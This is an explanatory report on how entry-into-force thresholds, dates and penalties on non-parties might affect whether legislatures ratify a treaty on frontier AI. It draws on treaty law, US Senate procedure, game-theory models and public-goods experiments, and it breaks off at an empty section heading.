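# Entry-into-force clauses and ratification incentives in international treaties on AI

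## How a treaty takes effect and where legislatures come in

An entry-into-force clause sets out when a treaty becomes binding and whose ratification is required first. Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound, and in many countries the government needs the legislature's approval before it can ratify. Years can pass between signing and entry into force, and some treaties never take effect. A treaty setting binding international rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would have to go through the same process.

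Drafters might shorten the wait by setting a date on which the treaty starts, making its start depend on a threshold of ratifications, or having its members put states that stay out at a disadvantage. The question is whether any of these devices makes a legislature act on a treaty it would otherwise have left pending.

### From adoption to entry into force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules of treaty-making. It did not enter into force until January 1980, and the United States has never ratified it. American courts and the executive branch nonetheless treat much of it as customary law, which binds states without ratification, according to Mulligan's *International Law and Agreements* (2023), a report for the US Congress's research staff.

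Negotiations end when the states adopt a text. At a conference, adoption requires a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the conference chooses another rule. Adoption does not commit any state to the substance of the treaty, but the articles on how states join and when the treaty takes effect apply from that moment, because otherwise no rule would govern the steps that follow.

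States then sign the treaty. A few treaties let a signature alone bind the state, but the United Nations handbook on final clauses (2003) describes this as rare in modern multilateral treaties. Governments normally sign subject to ratification, which gives them time to seek approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. Once the legislature has approved, the government signs an instrument of ratification and deposits it with the depositary, the official or government that keeps the treaty's records. Only the deposit counts internationally, so a state is not bound if its parliament approves the treaty but its government withholds the instrument. A state that missed the period for signature can accede instead, with the same legal effect.

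When the deposits satisfy the entry-into-force clause, a waiting period of thirty days to twelve months usually follows, in which states finish their domestic laws. The recent agreement on biodiversity in the high seas followed this sequence. States adopted it on 19 June 2023, it met its conditions on 19 September 2025, and the United Nations announced that it would enter into force 120 days later, on 17 January 2026. It binds only the states that joined. The United States signed, and the president sent the agreement to the Senate, but in August 2026 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* page still listed the last action on it as 18 December 2024. The United States is therefore a non-party, meaning a state that has neither ratified nor acceded, even if it has signed.

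### What signatories and outsiders owe

The one legal consequence of signing is that, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty falls well short of early compliance, and a government can end it by making clear that it does not intend to join, as the United States and Israel did with the statute of the International Criminal Court. States that have already ratified have the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is not "unduly delayed". The article does not require a government to put the treaty before its legislature, or a legislature to vote on it.

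Article 24 lets a treaty's drafters decide when it takes effect. If they don't specify, it takes effect once every negotiating state has consented. According to the United Nations handbook, this default has never governed a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to achieve. In practice, the entry-into-force clause therefore determines when a treaty takes effect.

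Article 25 allows states to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, before it has entered into force. The treaty can provide for this, or the negotiating states can agree on it separately, and a state can usually stop by giving notice that it will not become a party. States provisionally applied the 1994 agreement that revised the seabed-mining rules of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Provisional application suits urgent problems, but a government that already has the benefits of a treaty may have less reason to press its legislature for a vote. Commodity agreements provide weak evidence of this. Their members often bring them into force "provisionally" among the willing, and five of the six International Cocoa Agreements made between 1972 and 2003 had never entered into force definitively when the handbook appeared. But those agreements also had very demanding thresholds for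 entry into force, so provisional operation may have been more a response to the delay than a cause of it.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. The members of an AI treaty could not use it to order a non-party to stop training a model, but they could bind themselves to treat that state differently, for instance by refusing to sell it the controlled goods. A non-party penalty is a disadvantage that members impose on non-parties in this way, through their own conduct.

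### Four kinds of clause

Entry-into-force clauses vary widely in detail, but nearly all use one or more of four conditions. The United Nations handbook reprints an example of each.

| Kind of clause | What has to happen | Treaty | Words of the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted threshold | A set number of states ratify, whichever they are | Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, 2003 | "ninetieth day following the date of the deposit of the fortieth instrument" |
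| Named-state threshold | Particular listed states ratify | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | "instruments of ratification by all States listed in Annex 2 to this Treaty" |
| Weighted threshold | The ratifying states account for a set share of something | Kyoto Protocol on climate change, 1997 | "at least 55 per cent of the total carbon dioxide emissions for 1990" |
| Dated trigger | A fixed day arrives | Customs agreement on touring and road transport, 1949 | "shall enter into force on 1 January 1950" |

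Economists use "minimum participation rule" for any threshold that must be met before a treaty binds its members, so the term covers the first three rows.

Most treaties use a counted threshold, meaning they take effect once a set number of states have ratified them. The number can be as low as two, as in the 1956 convention on slavery, while the statute of the International Criminal Court required sixty. But even forty or sixty ratifications may not include the states that cause the problem. Named-state and weighted thresholds address this by preventing the treaty from taking effect until the important states have joined, though according to the handbook they normally delay entry into force.

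Entry-into-force clauses also affect how much each legislature's decision matters. The fortieth ratification of the tobacco convention could come from any state, so no parliament had much reason to think the treaty depended on it. The test ban treaty needs all 44 states in its annex, so any one of them can prevent it from taking effect. A state whose ratification decides whether the threshold is met is a pivotal state. Under a weighted clause, a large state can become pivotal gradually as others join or refuse. It is not obvious whether being pivotal makes a state more likely to ratify. A senator might act faster because the treaty depends on the Senate, or might realize that opposing the treaty has become an effective way to block it.

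Weighted clauses also need an agreed measure. The Kyoto Protocol defined its measure in the text, as the 1990 emissions that the industrialised countries had reported by the day of adoption. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) required ratification by states with two thirds of estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. It did not define the estimate, so the Secretary-General had to get the parties to confirm the figures before announcing that the protocol would take effect.

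Treaties rarely rely on a fixed date alone, because drafters cannot be sure of having the ratifications by then. The date usually comes with a threshold. The Montreal Protocol was to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states with the required share of consumption had ratified it, and otherwise ninety days after they had, and it took effect on time. Such a date is only the earliest possible start, and the clause does not penalize a state that misses it. Some drafters also provide for the conditions not being met. When the 2001 cocoa agreement missed its conditions, the governments that were ready met in June 2003 and put it into force among themselves from 1 October. States that have not ratified can also lose something on the day a treaty takes effect, as happened with the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997.

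### Who has to approve

In the United States, the Constitution requires the Senate's advice and consent to a treaty, by two thirds of the senators present. The president sends the treaty to the Senate, where the Committee on Foreign Relations can report it favourably, unfavourably or without recommendation, or take no action (Congressional Research Service, *Senate Consideration of Treaties*, 2026). If the treaty reaches the floor, the final vote is on a resolution of ratification, the text by which the Senate gives its consent. With all hundred senators present, 34 can defeat it. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities failed in December 2012, with 61 senators voting for it and 38 against.

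Senators can attach conditions to the resolution, each by simple majority. Reservations change what the United States takes on, understandings record how it reads a provision, and declarations state the Senate's position on related matters. Mulligan notes that the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting these conditions. The Senate's vote permits the president to ratify the treaty but does not itself ratify it.

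The United States makes most of its international commitments without this process. In international law, a "treaty" is any binding agreement between states, but Americans generally use the word only for agreements that the Senate has approved by a two-thirds vote. The rest are executive agreements. Congress authorises a congressional-executive agreement through ordinary legislation, which needs a majority in each house, although ending debate in the Senate may take 60 votes. The North American Free Trade Agreement took this form. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers, and presidents also conclude agreements under the authority of earlier treaties. Commentators whom Mulligan cites say that executive agreements make up more than 90 per cent of the total. The political scientist Jeffrey Peake found 95 per cent for modern presidents, according to Roll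 Call's *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most* (2022).

A president facing a hostile Senate may be able to submit an agreement to both houses of Congress instead of seeking the Senate's consent to a treaty, depending on the subject. No court has held that treaties and these congressional-executive agreements are fully interchangeable. Trade deals have often gone through both houses, whereas arms control has traditionally gone to the Senate. A 1961 statute, as amended, generally bars the executive from accepting militarily significant limits on forces or armaments except by treaty or by further legislation. Congress used legislation in 1972 to approve an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons. An agreement on frontier AI could plausibly be treated like either a trade deal or an arms control agreement.

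Bypassing the Senate has drawbacks. Marco Rubio, then a senator, said in 2022 that non-treaty agreements were "very likely to vanish with the election of a new president". Congress also knows less about them. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) found that the State Department reported 311 binding agreements and significant nonbinding instruments to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025, and that nearly a third of the reports were late. Nixon (2026) argues in *Congress Can’t Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn’t Know About* that even punctual reporting is a "poor substitute for affirmative consent".

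In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The Communist Party leadership has normally settled the matter by then, so a long delay more likely reflects the leadership's wishes than a crowded legislative calendar.

Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the British government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and may then ratify it unless either house has resolved against it. The House of Commons can block ratification indefinitely by repeating its objection, while the Lords can only make the government explain why it still wants to ratify. Parliament does not have to vote in favour of the treaty, but it must still legislate if the treaty requires a change in domestic law.

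The Council, which represents the member governments, concludes agreements for the European Union, and the European Parliament must consent to many of the important ones. If an agreement also covers powers that the member states have kept, each state usually ratifies it through its own procedure too. Entry-into-force clauses often do not count the EU's instrument toward the number required in addition to those of its members.

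### Why a treaty can wait for decades

British law lets the government ratify a treaty if Parliament does not object. In the United States, Senate inaction blocks ratification, and nobody has to answer for it. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee decides whether and when to hold hearings, according to *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice* (2014). Unlike a bill, a treaty does not lapse when a Congress ends, so no deadline forces a decision. The Senate can dispose of a treaty for good by postponing it indefinitely, but that takes a two-thirds vote, the same as approval, while leaving it in committee requires no vote.

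Some treaties have stayed in the Senate for decades. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's page on *Convention No. 87 Concerning Freedom of Association*, a labour treaty that protects the right to organise, dates the last action to 27 August 1949. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reached the Senate in 1994, and Hathaway (2008) described it as still languishing there in 2007. The Senate has occasionally reduced its backlog by returning treaties in batches, and the volume of Senate precedents from the government's printing office (GPO) mentions some that dated back to 1910.

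How typical this is depends on the period. The Senate approves most of the treaties it receives, according to the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records*. But Peake's research on the George W. Bush and Obama years, as summarised by Roll Call, found that most treaties stalled without a committee or floor vote. The two claims are compatible if the Archives is describing the Senate's whole history, as it seems to be. Delays can also occur before a treaty reaches the Senate. The United States signed the tobacco convention, but by 2012 neither Bush nor Obama had submitted it to the Senate.

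Senators have fairly plain incentives to delay a vote on a treaty. A floor debate takes time the majority leader could use for something else, and a recorded vote gives opponents something to use at the next election, while the treaty's benefits tend to be spread thinly and arrive late. Doing nothing leaves no vote to attack and breaks no international obligation, because the country has not yet accepted one. Laws force a vote in a few areas, but the ordinary treaty procedure does not. To change these incentives, a starting date, a threshold or a penalty would have to give delay a consequence that legislators notice.

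### What the evidence can show

Researchers can use game theory to work out when ratifying under a given clause benefits a self-interested state. These models mostly treat the state as a single decision-maker, so they leave out domestic obstacles such as a committee chairman who never schedules a hearing. In laboratory experiments, people play for money under similar rules. Because researchers assign the rules at random, they can attribute differences in behaviour to the rules, though the players are usually students and the game lasts an hour or so. Surveys can measure whether voters prefer a treaty with a particular clause, but the results are relevant to legislatures only to the extent that legislators expect voters to care.

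Ratification statistics cover real states over decades, but they have a selection problem because negotiators consider who is likely to ratify when they choose an entry-into-force clause. If treaties with low thresholds take effect quickly, the threshold may be the cause, or the drafters may have picked easy subjects. A simple correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Case histories give the closest view of how deadlines affect ratification. They can show that a committee scheduled a vote days before a deadline and that senators gave the deadline as their reason, but not what those senators would have done without it. Most of the useful cases also come from arms control, where governments may care more about the outcome than they do in other areas. Research on legislative procedure is narrower and shows who can bring a treaty to a vote and who can prevent one. For the US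 Senate, this means checking whether missing the date would hurt anyone with influence over the committee's chairman or the majority leader.

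## What game theory predicts about thresholds and penalties

Game theorists assume that each state decides whether to ratify a treaty based on its own interest, knowing that the others are doing the same. Most of their work on entry-into-force clauses comes from environmental economics, but the reasoning applies to any treaty under which one state's restraint benefits the others.

### Free riding

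Suppose that ten identical states are considering a treaty. Each state that joins gives up 4 and provides a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. If all ten join, each receives 10 and gives up 4, for a net gain of 6. But joining adds only 1 to a state's own benefits, so it leaves that state 3 worse off, however many others join. All ten therefore stay out, and each gets 0.

Free riding means enjoying a benefit without helping to provide it. Inside a country, the government can tax free riders, but nobody has that power over states. Barrett (1999) concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that states must find it in their own interest to join and comply.

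Free riding can cause large losses. In a simplified model in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015), a country that considers only its own welfare sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output multiplied by the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Ten equal countries would each charge a tenth of the efficient price. With the actual sizes of national economies, the average is about 12 per cent of the efficient price.

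States can do somewhat better by forming a group. In the ten-state example, suppose the members decide together whether to carry out the treaty, and do so only if it leaves them better off. With four members, each would give up 4 and get 4 back, for no net gain. With five, each would gain 1, and if one left, the other four would have no reason to continue, so the state that left would get 0. A sixth state, however, gets 5 by staying out and only 2 by joining. The agreement would therefore stop at five members, even if there were a hundred states.

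Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similarly pessimistic result with two more elaborate models. In one, membership, terms and outsiders' behaviour are determined jointly. In the other, states play the same game indefinitely and can punish each other, but only with punishments they would not later agree to waive. In both, agreements improve little on the outcome without cooperation when many countries share the resource.

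Stable groups are even smaller in Nordhaus's model, with two or three members, because countries also choose how much to cut emissions. A larger group sets a more demanding target, which makes leaving more tempting. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient price.

### Why a threshold can help

With a counted threshold of seven, the treaty binds nobody until seven states have ratified it. If six have ratified and the next state refuses, the treaty does not take effect and that state gets 0. If it ratifies, it gains 7 and gives up 4, leaving it with 3. This state is pivotal and cannot free ride, because there is no treaty without it. Each of the seven is in the same position as long as it expects exactly six others to ratify. The remaining three states stay out because they get 7 each by doing so, while any one of them would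 get only 4 by joining. Together the ten states get 42, compared with 30 from the five-member agreement and 60 if everyone joined.

*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) uses a three-stage model to explain why states that intend to stay out would accept such a clause. The countries first set the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. In equilibrium, all of them accept the threshold but only some sign, and the threshold holds that group together. In the ten-state example, an outsider benefits from the higher threshold because it gets 7 with a threshold of seven, but only 5 from the five-member agreement.

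States could also set the threshold at ten. Every state would then be pivotal, and each would get 6. In the model from *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), players vote for the efficient threshold, which here would be all ten, and the coalition then forms. The paper's laboratory results fit the model less neatly.

All of this depends on states believing that the threshold will hold. If one of the seven refuses, the other six could lower the threshold, go ahead and get 2 each. The state that refused would then get 6 instead of 3, so if it expects them to do this, it isn't pivotal. The same temptation arises with six members, but not with five, because the remaining four would gain nothing by going ahead. Governments do sometimes go ahead without meeting the original conditions, as they did with the 2001 cocoa agreement. A higher threshold is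 probably somewhat harder to lower when legislatures have already approved the text, since changing it could mean asking them again.

In the model in *Sign, then Ratify*, by contrast, the threshold has no effect on ratification, because a state that would refuse to ratify does better not to sign at all. The threshold instead affects the negotiations, where a group of states can use it to signal that it is committed to leading, which may bring in more signatories. This result requires governments to know, when they sign, whether they will be able to ratify. American presidents often don't, as with the tobacco convention and the high seas agreement.

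### Penalties and the tipping point

A threshold of seven still leaves three states outside, each with a payoff of 7. Suppose every member penalizes every outsider, and each penalty lowers the outsider's payoff by 0.5. With seven members, each outsider loses 3.5.

| Members already in | Outsider's payoff, no penalty | Outsider's payoff, with penalty | Payoff if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
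| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 6 |

The tipping point is six members, where a state does equally well inside or outside. Once seven are in, an outsider gets 3.5 by staying out and 4 by joining. The eighth state joins, which raises the penalty on the last two, and they join as well. Each of the ten states ends up with a payoff of 6, and none faces a penalty.

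Below the tipping point, the penalty is too weak to make joining worthwhile. The first state to join would still lose 3, so there are two stable outcomes, one with ten members and one with none. Barrett's 1999 article explains that sanctions can turn participation into a coordination game, in which a state prefers to join if enough others do, even though the underlying problem is still a prisoners' dilemma, in which states gain by free riding. Coordination can fail because a state that thought each of the other nine was as likely to stay out as to join would expect a payoff of 2.25 from staying out and 1.5 from joining, so it would stay out.

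Combining the penalty with a threshold of seven removes this risk. A state that ratifies early loses nothing, because the treaty does not bind it until seven have ratified. The seventh state to ratify gets 3 instead of 0. After that, the penalty makes joining better than staying out. A state therefore never does worse by ratifying.

The threshold must be high enough, though, that the next state gains by joining once the treaty is in force. If the threshold were five, the treaty could take effect with five members, and a sixth state would get 2.5 by staying out but only 2 by joining. Membership could then stay at five because the penalty would be too weak to attract anyone else. Drafters who lower a threshold so that a treaty starts sooner may run into this problem.

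*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) analyzes tariffs on outsiders in general terms. Let F be what a state saves by free riding (3 in the example), L the loss that one member's penalty causes an outsider (0.5), and G what a member gains by penalizing one outsider (0 so far). With N states, a lone outsider would lose L(N − 1), and a lone member would gain G(N − 1) by penalizing everyone else. If outsiders cannot retaliate, four games are possible.

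| Condition | Game | Who joins |
|---|---|---|
| F is larger than both | Prisoners' dilemma | Nobody |
| Only L(N − 1) is larger than F | Coordination | Everybody or nobody |
| Only G(N − 1) is larger than F | Chicken | Some states |
| Both are larger than F | Cooperation | Everybody |

In the coordination game, the tipping point is (F − G(N − 1)) / (L − G). In the ten-state example, this is 3 / 0.5, or six members. If members also gained 0.4 from penalizing each outsider, the first state would profit from joining alone, so there would be no tipping problem.

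Barrett had already modelled trade sanctions in this way in 1997. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, that model illustrates how the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties created a tipping point, while its minimum participation rule ensured that enough states acted together.

### Nordhaus's club

Nordhaus's proposal uses a penalty but no threshold. Members of a climate club would maintain a minimum carbon price at home and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of 15 regions, searching by computer for memberships that no group of regions would want to change.

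Without a tariff, no region joined. With a target price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2 per cent was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff secured more than 90 per cent of the potential gains, while at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff left some regions out.

A treaty that requires more of its members needs a heavier penalty for staying out. A higher carbon price, for example, makes membership more expensive but does not raise the tariff's cost to outsiders. Similarly, if joining cost 6 instead of 4 in the ten-state example, an outsider facing nine members would get 4.5 by staying out and 4 by joining. The penalty would then be too small to make even the last state join, although each state would still gain 4 if all ten joined.

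Nordhaus uses the United States as an example, assuming a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 4 per cent and the other high-income countries already in the club. Compared with staying out, joining would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year without the tariff but leave it $44.1 billion better off with it. Only $15.6 billion of that $52.3 billion difference comes from escaping other countries' tariffs, and the remaining $36.7 billion comes from tariffs the United States would itself charge the countries still outside the club.

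Most of the incentive in this case therefore depends on outsiders accepting the tariffs. Nordhaus assumes that amended trade rules would forbid them to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg find such a promise hard to believe, because countries refrain from imposing tariffs only when they expect retaliation. When their model allows retaliation, only the prisoners' dilemma and the coordination game remain. In the coordination game, full membership gives countries a higher payoff, but having no treaty is the safer choice. On Nordhaus's figures, losing the whole $36.7 billion would still leave the United States $7.4 billion better off inside the club, but retaliation could cost it more than that.

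Nordhaus also assumes that countries pursue national economic welfare and that they ratify and implement whatever they negotiate. His model is therefore a poor guide to legislatures, because it takes for granted ratification, which legislatures control. The model also covers only a single period, as Nordhaus (2021) notes of early club models in *Dynamic climate clubs*. It can show whether a state would join, but not how soon.

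### How thresholds and penalties fail

Unanimity works well in the ten-state example only because the states are identical. If one of them faced a cost of 11 instead of 4, it would lose 1 by ratifying even if everyone else joined, so it would refuse. Under a threshold of ten, the other nine would then get nothing, although they could have had 5 each without it.

This risk grows quickly with the number of states the clause requires. If each of ten states independently has a 95 per cent chance of being willing to ratify, there is about a 60 per cent chance that all ten are willing and a 99.9 per cent chance that at least seven are. For 44 named states, the number in the test ban treaty, the chance that all are willing is about 10 per cent. A treaty on frontier AI could face the same difficulty if any one of several states could cause the harm alone, because the treaty would need all of them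 and each would have a veto.

A state that is willing to ratify can still demand something for doing so, which economists call hold-up. When six states have ratified and need a seventh, its ratification is worth 3 to each of them, or 18 in total, and it can ask for a share. Its threat to refuse is not fully credible, since it would also lose 3 if the treaty failed. Hold-up is much easier under a named-state threshold, because the six cannot turn to another state as they may be able to under a counted threshold.

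The Kyoto Protocol seems to have had this problem. Barrett (2008) recounts in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that after the United States declined to ratify, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for carbon sinks such as forests before ratifying. Barrett attributes this to their fear that industry would move to countries without limits. But the weighted threshold probably strengthened their position, because without the United States, the protocol could not enter into force unless most of the other large industrialised emitters ratified.

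Paying states to join can also make an agreement unstable. In Nordhaus's example, three countries divide a gain of 300 equally, but any two of them can change the division. Two could agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and the third could then offer one of them more than 110. No division is stable, so Nordhaus's club rules out payments between members.

States may also wait for others to meet the threshold. With a threshold of seven and no penalty, each state would rather be an outsider with a payoff of 7 than a member with a payoff of 3. Suppose that all ten states decide independently and ratify with the same probability. In one equilibrium, nobody ratifies. In the other, each state ratifies with a probability of about 61 per cent, and the treaty gets at least seven ratifications only about 42 per cent of the time.

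In practice, states ratify one at a time and can see how many others have ratified. If a state convinces the others early on that it will not ratify, they have to reach the threshold without it. A state that cannot convince them may still delay, because refusing to ratify this year does not usually kill the treaty. The pivotal state in the example permanently loses 3, whereas a legislature that postpones its vote loses only the benefits the treaty would have brought in the meantime. A threshold therefore puts less pressure on a legislature when states have no deadline for meeting it.

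In a 2008 article, Barrett is sceptical about conditional commitments in general. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon and energy tax if the other rich countries did the same. They refused, and it dropped the tax. Barrett judges that Kyoto's threshold also did little to change behaviour. But Kyoto had no penalty for staying out, so its record doesn't show that thresholds are useless. When Nordhaus ran his model without a tariff, starting with the industrialised countries that had Kyoto targets, cooperation collapsed in every run.

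Penalties also have to be believable. Suppose each penalty a member imposes on an outsider lowers both states' payoffs by 0.5. With seven members and three outsiders, each member loses 1.5 by imposing penalties, half of what it gains from the treaty. If the outsiders hold out, the members will want to stop. Even if the members continue, an eighth state would get 3 by joining and 3.5 by staying out, so the treaty would need eight members before the rest followed.

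Barrett gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, whose parties could suspend a country's right to trade emission permits if it broke the rules. But suspending a large seller would raise the price for countries that buy permits, and suspending a large buyer would hurt those that sell them, so some members would always have a reason to object. Barrett adds that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe, and that outsiders who regard a treaty as unfair may retaliate. Members might also weaken the treaty's obligations so that they never have to use the penalty. A penalty is more credible when it benefits the states imposing it, as Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's trade ban did.

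### What a legislature gets if it does nothing

The models so far treat each state as a single player. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes negotiation as a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other, and each must also win approval at home from a legislature or any other group whose consent it needs. Putnam calls the agreements that would win this approval the government's "win-set". A deal is possible only if the win-sets overlap. A government may sign in good faith and then fail to win approval at home, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. To other states, this looks much like free riding, but making free riding less profitable for the government will not necessarily prevent it.

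Legislators voting on an agreement can only accept it or go without one. Putnam infers that the less they would lose by having no agreement, the smaller the win-set, or the range of agreements they would ratify. A date can increase that loss if a penalty starts on it. Suppose that seven of the ten states have ratified, the treaty is in force, and penalties on outsiders begin on 1 January. Until then, the eighth state gets 7 if its legislature does nothing and 4 if it approves the treaty. From 1 January, the state gets 3.5 if its legislature does nothing. Without a penalty, that payoff would stay at 7 after the date passed, and the legislature would have no new reason to act.

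A supermajority rule raises the penalty needed for ratification. Suppose a hundred senators all count the national gain from ratifying, but each also expects a personal political gain or loss, and these personal amounts are spread evenly between −1 and 1. With a penalty of 0.5 per member, ratification is worth 0.5 to the country and about 75 senators vote for it. With a penalty of 0.45, ratification is worth only 0.15 and about 57 vote for it, which is a majority but less than the two thirds that a treaty needs.

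Senators consider more than a treaty's total gains and losses for the country. Putnam expects the people most affected by an agreement to have special influence over ratification, at least when its costs or benefits are concentrated. Most citizens of a large, self-sufficient country such as the United States lose little if there is no agreement. A penalty that falls on a few well-organised firms could therefore have more effect than a larger one spread across the economy. Publicity about a deadline might not help. According to Putnam, politicising an issue often brings in groups that care less about the cost of having no agreement.

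Difficulty ratifying a treaty at home can also help a government negotiate abroad. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators. The two-thirds requirement also lets the last few senators needed demand something from the president. *The Ratification Premium*, which examines arms control, treats deals with other political elites as one way dovish presidents can overcome the constraints on them.

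Barrett's 2008 article describes a trade dispute in which a threat with a deadline worked. The United States imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then scheduled its own tariffs for December 2003, less than a year before the presidential election, and aimed them at politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before that date, so the European tariffs never took effect. But he could lift them without the Senate's consent, which he would have needed to ratify a treaty.

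## What experiments and surveys found

In theory, a state ratifies when the treaty would fail without it, and a large enough penalty for staying out leads the remaining states to ratify too. Experimenters have tested both predictions with people playing games for money. In most of these games, a player can give up some money to benefit the whole group, much as a state accepts limits under a treaty.

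### Refusing to carry free riders

In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) let groups of six choose their own threshold. Each player started a round with a unit worth 10 points. Giving it up added 4.5 points to everyone's earnings, including the giver's. In half of the groups, every contribution counted, so the group earned most if all six joined. In the other half, contributions after the third added nothing, so the group earned most with three members and three free riders. Making benefits slightly unequal in some groups made little difference.

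The players had a minute to vote on the minimum membership, and the most popular number won. They then had another minute to join or refuse, and could see how many others had already joined or refused. Twelve groups played 20 rounds each.

| | All six needed | Three enough |
|---|---|---|
| Group chose the efficient threshold | 71.7% of rounds | 49.2% of rounds |
| Players met that threshold once chosen | 95.4% | 47.5% |
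| Efficient agreement formed | 68.3% of rounds | 23.3% of rounds |
| Any agreement formed | 85.0% of rounds | 47.5% of rounds |

Players who blocked an agreement that needed only three members gave up money by doing so. When benefits were equal, a member of a three-player agreement earned 13.5 points, compared with 10 if the agreement failed, but each outsider earned 23.5. Groups failed to meet a threshold of three in 31 rounds, and in 18 of those rounds the player who blocked the agreement had voted for that threshold.

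McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal outcomes. The same dislike could explain why these groups set the threshold at six in about a quarter of rounds. With six members, each player earned 13.5, the same as a member of a three-player agreement, so the higher threshold only took away the outsiders' extra 10. Players may also have refused in one round to push others to join in the next, since the same six people stayed together. The version published in 2015 reshuffled the groups to limit this, but players still often blocked profitable agreements.

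Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, found a similar reluctance in an experiment with no numerical threshold. Each group had four players, who started with 20 points each. Every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each player in one treatment and 0.65 in the other. Players first said whether they were willing to bind themselves to contribute everything. Those who were willing were told how many of them there were and then voted on the agreement, which took effect only if they all voted for it. Members shared a cost of 2 points. An agreement needed three members to be worthwhile at the lower return and two at the higher.

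Groups formed agreements in 43 per cent of cases at the lower return and 61 per cent at the higher one. Most of these agreements included all four players. When exactly three players were willing to join at the lower return, they went ahead only 23 per cent of the time, although each would have earned about 23 points rather than the 20 each would get if nobody contributed. The fourth player, who stayed out, would have earned 44. When all four were willing, they went ahead 69 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent in the last five rounds.

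Kosfeld and colleagues also ran groups that had no way to form an agreement. At the lower return, the option of an agreement raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points. At the higher return, it raised them from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference that could be due to chance. When players at the higher return failed to agree, their contributions averaged only 8.5 points, so a failed agreement may be worse than having no way to form one, though the evidence for this is weak.

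McEvoy and colleagues had no such comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much their threshold helped. Their groups earned 87.5 per cent of the maximum when all six members had to join, which they compare with averages of 22 to 60.5 per cent in three similar experiments without a threshold. The lowest average comes from *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in which few players joined an agreement that required members to take full account of each other's benefits. The highest comes from Kosfeld and colleagues, but it is a share of the possible gain from cooperating, not of maximum earnings. By that measure, McEvoy's groups reached about 80 per cent when everyone had to join and about a third when three were enough. The threshold still looks helpful when it covers everyone, although the experiments also differed in group size and payoffs.

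These results are a problem for a counted threshold. In theory, pivotal states tolerate free riders, but many players would not. Requiring everyone to join removes that objection, but it becomes harder as the group grows. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) found that agreements like those in the 2009 experiment almost never formed when groups grew from four people to eight or twelve. A named-state threshold covering a handful of countries may therefore be much more practical than one covering 44.

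### Who joins first

Larger groups can do better when someone else sets the threshold and players can watch each other decide. *Not It*, a 2010 experiment by McEvoy, put 80 people into groups of ten that changed from round to round. Each contribution paid everyone in the group 3 experimental dollars. Contributing cost 7 in the treatment with a threshold of three members and about 15 in the treatment with a threshold of six. Each threshold was the smallest membership at which members gained. Groups met the threshold of three in 96.2 per cent of rounds and the threshold of six in 61.5 per cent.

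In theory, players should refuse as early as they can, because the last ones left are pivotal and have to join. When the threshold was six, at least half of the players in each of the first four positions did refuse. When it was three, most of the early players joined, and those who wanted to free ride waited until others had met it. Players followed the theoretical solution exactly in only four of the 104 rounds.

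The higher threshold did not produce more cooperation. Averaged over all rounds, about four players contributed in each treatment. Agreements with a threshold of three often attracted extra members, while 88 per cent of those with a threshold of six stopped at exactly six. When a treaty's price was high and there was no penalty, few players joined if it would go ahead without them.

It is not clear how much of the difference came from the threshold, because the reward for free riding rose with it. When six players joined, a member earned about 11 experimental dollars and an outsider 26. McEvoy suggests that some players may have blocked agreements to stop others from free riding.

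Both of McEvoy's experiments also set a strict deadline, which most treaties lack. A player who did not decide in time counted as refusing, and the chance to form that round's agreement was gone. Because every group faced a deadline, the experiments cannot separate its effect from that of the threshold, and they probably overstate what a threshold would do alone.

### Adding a trade penalty

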